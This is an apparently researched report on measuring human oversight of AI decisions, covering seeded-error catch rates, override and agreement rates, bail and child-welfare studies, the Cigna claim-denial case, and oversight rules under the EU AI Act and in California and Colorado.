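Researchers now plant errors in AI-written work to test how well people and AI can catch them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, a catch rate of about one third.

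Catch rates depend heavily on which errors the tester plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, and graded them by severity. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. The weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors.

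Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that people may also find omissions particularly hard to spot, because they have to notice that something is missing. A test with only inserted mistakes will therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer protects patients.

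Litvak did not measure false positives, so these results don't show whether the system with 71 catches was the best at telling errors from correct work or just flagged the most items.

Planted errors can also help explain why a reviewer misses mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another company. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. The errors it missed were in figures it had not looked up, so more time would have helped it more than training in recognising mistakes.

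### How a catch rate can mislead

Severity can distort a result even when every seeded error is realistic. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones. If the organisation plants equal numbers of each, her measured catch rate is 60%. If 80% of the AI's real errors are subtle, her actual catch rate is:

*20% × 90% + 80% × 30% = 42%*

The organisation can correct for this by weighting its results if an audit has shown how common each kind of error is. The bias can also make the measured catch rate too low. Radiologists had originally missed some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues inserted, and a test made up entirely of such cases would make a competent reader look poor.

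Seeding also raises the error rate that reviewers encounter. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, adding 40 cases with seeded errors raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 4.8%. In *Counting the Bandages*, looking up every figure in a draft took 27 minutes and missing an error lost ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The AI reviewer checked more when the researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common. The experiment did not involve people, but a person who weighed time in the same way would skim before the test and check thoroughly during it.

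An organisation could plant errors less often, but at one per 200 cases it would need 4,000 cases to plant 20. It could also plant errors permanently at a steady rate, as airports do. The reviewers' extra vigilance would then be part of their normal work, so the catch rate would be measured under the same conditions in which they meet real errors. It would no longer show how they would perform if the planting stopped.

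Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted kind of error and little else. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of bags and a gun in 1%. Searching for both did not make people better at finding the gun. Frequent planted targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one, such as when all of them were tools. If a hospital plants only missed bleeds, its radiologists may be no more alert to a scan filed under the wrong patient's name.

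Some failures do not fit into a single seeded case. An AI may treat one group of applicants slightly worse across hundreds of decisions, each of which looks defensible, or it may break down and produce a run of errors, as in the heart-sound study. An organisation also cannot plant a kind of error that nobody there has imagined. A blind audit of ordinary acceptances is more likely to find such an error, because auditors look for the right answer to each case rather than a particular mistake.

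## Comparing results with and without the reviewer

Seeded errors measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, but not whether her involvement improves decisions. To find that out, an organisation can compare the results when the AI decides alone, when the person decides alone, and when the person decides with the AI's advice.

### Helping the person and helping the AI

In the judgment-first example, the AI's advice raised the reviewer's accuracy by 14.1 percentage points, but her overrides made the final decisions 0.9 points less accurate than the AI's alone. The first figure shows that the AI helps the reviewer, and only the second measures the effect of her oversight. If a hospital publishes only the first, its review can look successful even though it slightly reduces accuracy.

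*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found the same pattern. It expressed the 370 results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

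| People with AI, compared with | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still less than the AI alone. When they classified images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

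In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly apply to people who could override the AI. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. As AI improves, more tasks will fall in the last row, where adding a person lowered performance on average.

### When nobody can learn the right answer

Researchers can score these experiments because they know the right answers. In many real decisions, the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the right answer. For example, if a judge at a bail hearing releases a defendant before trial, the court will later see whether the defendant misses a hearing or commits a crime. If she detains the defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. This is called the *selective labels* problem because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the cases that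 the decision-maker selected.

An auditor can therefore score an override only when the judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, because the defendant's conduct after release shows who was right. When the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, there is no such conduct to observe. Leaving out these detentions does not solve the problem, because judges choose whom to detain, and the people they release may differ from the rest.

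In Angelova and colleagues' records from 62 bail judges, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all have misbehaved.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Random assignment is one way round the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that used it in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the person on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the scores and the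 recommendation in each of 1,891 cases.

Because the two groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. The invented figures below show how.

| Per 1,000 people | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 120 | 110 |
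| Signature bond, behaved well | 580 | 610 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 300 | 280 |

With the recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 30 more people who went on to behave well. Both groups contain the same number of such people, so she must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 30 fewer. She also gave signature bonds to 10 fewer people who misbehaved. In general:

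*change in wrong decisions = change in bonds for people who misbehaved − change in bonds for people who behaved well*

Here the change is −10 − 30 = −40. The recommendation prevented 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 people, but nobody can tell whether the total fell from 200 to 160 or from 300 to 260. The method assumes that the recommendation affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so it requires that judges not tell them what the algorithm recommended.

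In the actual trial, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the number of wrong decisions judges made, but it raised their rate of agreement with the algorithm from 69.9% to 75.5%. By the earlier formula, *h* is 0.70 and *d* is about 0.19, so judges followed the recommendation in roughly a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

The court never let the algorithm decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. The uncertainty comes from cases where the algorithm would have given a signature bond but the judge did not. These were only 7% to 9% of cases, so the range was narrow enough to be useful. The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. When the researchers counted only violent crime as misbehaviour, the algorithm would also have made more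 wrong decisions overall.

Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judges. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced Llama 3. The trial results are provisional because they cover only about 40% of the enrolled cases.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Where a court will not randomise recommendations, researchers can sometimes use differences between judges instead. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked rotating shifts, so each case went to a judge almost at random. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

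The method has three steps.

1. Estimate how many defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone. A judge who releases almost everyone comes close to revealing this. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The estimate was 14.7%.

2. Repeat the estimate for defendants below each risk score. This gives the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce if it released only the people below that score.

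3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A lenient judge is then compared with an equally lenient algorithm, so any difference comes from which people each would release.

This comparison produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

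An estimated 69% of judges also did worse than chance. If defendants were released at random, 14.7% of those released would be expected to misbehave, whatever the release rate, but the actual figure was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have misbehaved, so on average they detained less risky people than they released. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6.

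The result depends on extending the line beyond the judges' actual release rates. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also had to assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, which is the only aim the law in that city allows. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct.

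The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck is unlikely to explain all of the differences between judges. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for statistical noise. But better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust.

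Changes in agreement can be just as uninformative. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Why the two bail studies point in different directions

The judges in Dane County did better than their algorithm, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. The judges and algorithms were different, and the researchers also treated leniency differently.

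In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judges imposed it in about 25%. Suppose that 5% of people would commit a violent crime on a signature bond, and that two decision-makers choose whom to bail at random, one at each of these rates:

*bail for 36%: 64% × 5% + 36% × 95% = 37.4% wrong*

*bail for 25%: 75% × 5% + 25% × 95% = 27.5% wrong*

A lenient decision-maker can make fewer wrong decisions than a strict one even if neither can tell dangerous people from safe ones. So some of the Dane County judges' advantage may come from leniency alone. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of leniency by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate.

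The Dane County comparison combines how well judges distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people (their sensitivity, in signal detection theory) with how much risk they require before imposing bail (their criterion). The other comparison comes closer to measuring sensitivity alone. A county that wants to avoid unnecessary bail can reasonably value overrides that correct a harsh algorithm, even if the judges rank people by risk no better than the algorithm does.

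Neither study gives much reason to expect large benefits from pairing a judge with an algorithm. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty tool

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool created a rare chance to see whether reviewers resist wrong scores in real work. The county's screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labeled as "mandatory" the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

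Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases flagged by mistake | 57% |
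| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags. In this report's terms, the catch rate was 43% and the false override rate was somewhat below 34%, a modest difference. Screeners did much better when the displayed score was too low, investigating those cases about twice as often as other cases with similar displayed scores.

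A screener who ignored the tool could produce the same pattern, because the families with wrongly low scores had more warning signs in their records. But the screeners did not ignore it. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They seem to have used the score while continuing to rely on other information.

Social workers' later decisions also supported the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence also has the selective labels problem, because nobody visited the families that screeners decided not to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore could not tell whether children would have been safer under the tool alone.

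The fault was also unusually easy to work around. Screeners had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they did not have to find a flaw in how the tool worked. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start work after such a tool is in place would do as well.

### Teachers who let an obvious error stand

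A reviewer who has the right information may still fail to correct an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10, along with a checklist showing which of the five answers were right. This made the fair mark easy to work out. It was 8 for teachers whose exercise had four right answers and 2 for those whose exercise had only one. Whether the teachers read that a colleague or an AI system had given the 5 was also random.

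The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. They call this distance the "grading fairness gap", although it measures accuracy and does not compare groups of students. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark too harsh** | 1.38 | 1.58 |
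| **Mark too lenient** | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points after adjustment for differences between the teachers, which is 22% of the distance under the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a true effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

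The trial of physicians who received faulty AI advice lacked this comparison, in which only the stated source of the error changes. Teachers were less willing to override a mark because they thought a machine had given it, at least when the mark was harsh. But most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI, since teachers were also well over a point off when they thought a colleague had given the mark. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise without seeing the 5, so it cannot show how much of this error came from anchoring.

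Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so they may have been partly justifying that choice.

### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

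Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies on human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He thinks the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers shift blame for a bad algorithm onto its operators. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works in a particular setting before they rely on it. He does not want governments to hand decisions over to algorithms instead.

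The results for most of the bail judges support Green's argument. The child-welfare screeners and the best tenth of the judges are exceptions, but an agency could not have identified those judges from their override rates. His demand for evidence therefore holds up better than any general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

One difference in the exceptions is that the reviewers make better use of *private information*, meaning information that they have and the AI lacks. The screeners had the calls and the correct records. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists performed better when they received background information about the patient, but AI predictions did not help them on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although the two overlap.

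Private information can also make overrides worse. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better and worse judges used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way but differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people with recorded warning signs, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

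The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not detectably change.

Expertise seems to help when it makes the person better than the AI at the task, as with the bird images. A job title or a long career is a poor substitute for measuring that skill. Among the judges, neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted performance, and former police officers were less likely than others to be among the better judges. Many of the Greek teachers failed to correct the mark fully, even though they were experts and had a checklist.

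Feedback may matter too, because people need to learn when the AI is wrong before they can override it well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Only 10 had conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, people with AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30). When they received explanations without feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

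The positive figure comes from 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. If feedback does help, selective labels are a problem for reviewers as well as researchers. A bail judge eventually hears about some of the people she should not have released, but she never learns which people she detained unnecessarily. A radiologist is easier to help, because her hospital can show her the results of a blind audit, including the errors she accepted.

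## Using the rates in monitoring and in rules

Few organisations can run a blind audit or a randomised trial every month, so between these checks managers read other figures that the software already collects. Each figure has both an innocent explanation and a suspicious one.

| Signal | Suspicious reading | Innocent reading | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very short reviews** | Nobody examined the case | The case was simple, or the reviewer had already studied it | Time careful reviewers on similar cases |
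| **Key evidence not opened** | The reviewer relied on the AI's answer | The evidence reached her another way | Seed errors that only this evidence reveals |
| **Falling override rate** | The reviewer has grown complacent | The reviewer has learned, or the AI has improved | Measure the AI's error rate and the reviewer's two rates again |
| **One reviewer overrides far less than others** | She approves by reflex | She gets easier cases, or it is chance | Assign cases at random and give everyone the same seeded errors |
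| **Overrides do not rise when the AI reports low confidence** | The reviewer ignores warnings | The AI's confidence says little about its accuracy | Compare the AI's error rates at each confidence level |

### Review time and the Cigna case

In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. According to the article, the US health insurer used a system called PxDx to flag claims for certain tests and treatments when the patient's diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for them. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

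At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have reviewed most of these claims individually. The figure does not show how many denials were wrong. Cigna defended PxDx as a simple way to match codes and said it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. If a matching rule was enough to decide these claims, a doctor's reading might have changed few of them, but in that case the doctor's signature was no evidence that a denial was right. Leaders of a congressional committee questioned Cigna about the system in May 2023, and patients in California sued the company that July.

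A very short review time is more informative than a long one because it can show that no check took place, whereas a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the case open while doing something else. The time needed depends on the task. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses photographs of drivers as an example. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether that person is breaking the law.

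Average times can also hide the problem. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 cases averages 30 seconds per case. She may have spent about 30 seconds on every case, or two seconds on each of the 970 she accepted and more than 15 minutes on each of the 30 she overrode. A manager should look at the spread of times and examine acceptances separately, because any errors she missed are among the cases she accepted.

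Records of opened evidence have similar limits. If a bleed appears on only one image, a radiologist who never opened that image did not find it there, but opening the image does not prove that a radiologist understood it. A reviewer may also have a good reason not to open a file. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, had heard the original calls, which a log of opened documents would not show.

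### Why an override rate falls

Suppose a reviewer initially averages 30 overrides per 1,000 cases, of which 20 catch errors and 10 are false. Her average later falls to 22. The table shows three changes that would each produce this fall.

| | At the start | Complacency | Learning | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Caught errors | 20 | 13 | 20 | 12 |
| False overrides | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
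| **Override rate** | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| **Catch rate** | 40% | 26% | 40% | 40% |
| **Wrong final decisions** | 40 | 46 | 32 | 28 |

Complacency makes the final decisions worse, while learning and a better AI improve them. A fall in the override rate that lasts only a month could also be due to chance. With an underlying rate of 3%, the monthly count of overrides would usually vary between about 20 and 40.

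To tell the explanations apart, the organisation needs a blind audit to measure the AI's error rate and seeded errors to measure the reviewers' catch rate, both before and after overrides fell. Dates of software updates also help. If overrides fell in the week a new version arrived, the new version is a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one. A better AI can also make its reviewers less attentive. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks have started to worry about this.

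Coding agents provide a real example of a falling rate. In *Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its later figure, given at the start of this report, was 97%, so rejections fell from 7% to 3%. The two percentages cannot show whether the agent improved, users became more careless, or the mix of users and commands changed.

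Users can also change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A manager who counted only rejected approval prompts would miss this shift from approving each step to watching and interrupting. More interruptions do not prove better oversight, because a user may interrupt just to add an instruction.

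### Differences between reviewers

Small numbers make reviewers look more different than they are. Suppose ten equally careful reviewers each handle 100 cases a month, with a 3% chance of overriding any given case. There is a 39% chance that at least one of them will override nothing that month. A manager who investigated every reviewer with no overrides would often be investigating someone whose result was due to chance.

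Larger differences that persist may come from the cases each reviewer receives. A senior radiologist may receive the hardest scans, on which the AI makes more errors, and therefore override more often than a junior colleague. Assigning scans at random removes this explanation, but the override rates still don't show which radiologist is better, as with the bail judges whose override rates were similar.

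### Overrides and the AI's stated confidence

Many systems display a confidence level with each recommendation. If reviewers override low-confidence recommendations more often, they appear to be paying attention, but this is a good sign only if the confidence levels are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the AI is right.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on half the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Some labels were misleading, showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one.

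| Situation | AI highly confident | AI not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, AI wrong: final answer wrong | 32% | 12% |
| Person wrong at first, AI right: final answer still wrong | 35% | 86% |

These percentages follow from the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report. People followed the label whether or not it was accurate. Advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was suitable, but by only 2 when it was misleading. Each combination appeared on just a few puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of this gap.

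Overriding the AI more often when it reports low confidence can look sensible even when most of those overrides are false. Suppose the AI in the running example reports low confidence in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and the reviewer overrides 20 of those and 10 of the other 900. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about 5 of the 100 low-confidence recommendations are wrong, so at least 15 of the 20 overrides are false.

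Even when the software's confidence labels are calibrated, the reviewer may be reacting only to the label. An auditor can test this by looking only at the low-confidence cases. If the reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often in those cases, she adds nothing to the software's warning.

### What happens when a rate becomes a target

According to *Goodhart's law*, the override rate stops being a good measure once managers set a target for it, because people can change the rate without changing what it was supposed to represent.

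Suppose a manager knows the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and tells the inattentive reviewer, who overrides 3%, to override 5%. She can comply by overriding 20 more recommendations at random. About 19 of those recommendations will be right, so wrong final decisions rise from 76 to about 94. Her override rate now equals the AI's error rate, which makes it look as if she has caught every error.

A cap on overrides, by contrast, can prevent reviewers from correcting errors. If the careful reviewer may override at most 1% of cases, she can correct no more than 10 of the AI's 50 errors. Her catch rate falls from 56% to 20% at best, while her agreement rate rises to 99%.

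Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but TechDispatch describes local managers who discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A low override rate in those offices would be weak evidence of the algorithm's quality.

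Targets for speed can have the same effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records to identify supposed overpayments. Employees were responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

Reviewers may also avoid overriding recommendations even without an explicit target. TechDispatch points out that they may fear the consequences if the recommendation later turns out to be right. If an organisation investigates every false override but never looks for missed errors, accepting the recommendation is safer for the reviewer.

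A target that combines the catch rate with the false override rate is harder to meet with token overrides, because random overriding raises the false override rate along with the catch rate. Seeded errors and blind audits can measure both rates without the reviewer knowing in advance which cases will count.

### What the rules require

Neither an override rate nor an agreement rate counts as proof of effective oversight under the EU AI Act or the new rules in California and Colorado.

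| Rule | What it requires | What a rate can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Overrides show that reviewers have used this power |
| **California, test of human involvement** | Understanding of the output, review of other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Overrides suggest that reviewers have authority |
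| **Colorado, test of whether the law covers a tool** | Evidence to rebut a presumption that the output influenced the decision | A contrary decision is relevant evidence in that case |
| **Colorado, meaningful human review** | A trained reviewer with authority who considers the primary evidence and does not default to the output | Neither rate shows whether the reviewer defaulted |

Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, which must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, two people must normally confirm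 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

None of these provisions sets a minimum catch rate. A supplier can comply with Article 14 by making effective oversight possible, but a hospital that buys the system still has to find out whether its own reviewers achieve it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

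TechDispatch asks for more evidence than Article 14 does, but it has no legal force and does not represent EDPS policy. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. It accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but questions whether the officers were exercising independent judgment. It advises organisations to presume that a system is in effect deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It also recommends regular external audits and calls for standard measures of how well oversight detects and corrects errors, for which the catch rate would be an obvious candidate.

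California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Clicking "approve" is not enough to count as involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

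Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers more systems. It applies to tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, meaning that the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in the decision. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026.

According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that a score or recommendation influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the process. They include the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but this manager can probably rebut it with evidence of their own review of the candidates, whereas a manager who just hires the top name on the AI's list cannot.

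The evidence that counts includes an independent analysis of substantial other information, enough time for that analysis, relevant expertise, the authority to decide, and a decision that contradicts the AI's output. Employers therefore have a reason to want some overrides on record, but a recruiter who rejected the AI's advice about one applicant may still have accepted its advice about all the others without checking.

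The draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gave agreement a larger role, presuming influence only when the output was also consistent with the final decision. In one version, the listed evidence against influence included a judgment recorded before the decision-maker saw the output, which is the record that judgment-first review creates. In Staney's account of the adopted rules, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption. That trigger fits the anchoring experiments better, because a score can influence how someone weighs a case even if the final decision goes against it.

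The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the review was good or the decision fair. If a covered tool contributes to a refusal, the applicant can ask for a "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide where commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This requirement concerns *d*, the share of would-be disagreements in which the reviewer gives way. An agreement rate alone cannot show *d*, but judgment-first review or an experiment can. Staney reports that the organisation has 45 days to finish the review and that AI may not assist in it.

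Businesses have objected to the rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies needed at least a year to prepare. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this promise does not bind future enforcement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in early December 2026 a court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI was delaying enforcement, and Staney noted that the adopted rules were not yet final.

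### A model report

Suppose the hospital in the running example wants to report on its careful reviewer. It has the log of 1,000 cases, a blind audit of all 30 overrides and 400 randomly chosen acceptances, and results from 40 seeded errors over the previous six months. The auditors found that 28 of the overrides were right and that 9 of the 400 accepted recommendations were wrong. That error rate suggests the reviewer missed about 22 errors across all 970 acceptances.

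| Figure | Result | 95% interval | How the hospital obtained it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | 3.0% | Exact for these cases; 2.1% to 4.3% as a long-run rate | Log of all 1,000 cases | Whether the overrides were right |
| **AI error rate** | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.9% | Blind audit | Errors that the auditors also missed |
| **Catch rate, real errors** | 56% | 41% to 71% | Blind audit | How much harm the missed errors caused |
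| **Catch rate, seeded errors** | 60% | 45% to 74% | 24 of 40 seeded errors caught | Whether real errors are equally hard to spot |
| **False override rate** | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.8% as a long-run rate | 2 false overrides among about 950 right recommendations | How much harm each one caused |

The intervals account for chance but not for auditors' mistakes. The two catch rates are close. If the reviewer had caught 95% of the seeded errors but 56% of the real ones, the hospital should have suspected that the seeded errors were too easy to catch.

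The audit also shows that the review produced 26 more right decisions than accepting every recommendation would have. This figure does not depend on the sample of acceptances, because accepting a recommendation leaves the AI's answer unchanged. An organisation that audits only its overrides can therefore still find out whether they helped overall, provided each case has two options.

The hospital could report that reviewers corrected 28 errors, introduced 2, and probably missed between 12 and 41. That is more useful to a patient or regulator than an agreement rate of 97%.

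The report should also list what the hospital did not measure. The hospital does not know how often the reviewer would have disagreed with the AI if she had judged the cases first, or whether she would notice if the system suddenly broke down. It also does not know whether the missed errors affect some groups of patients more than others, because nine errors in a sample are too few to tell.
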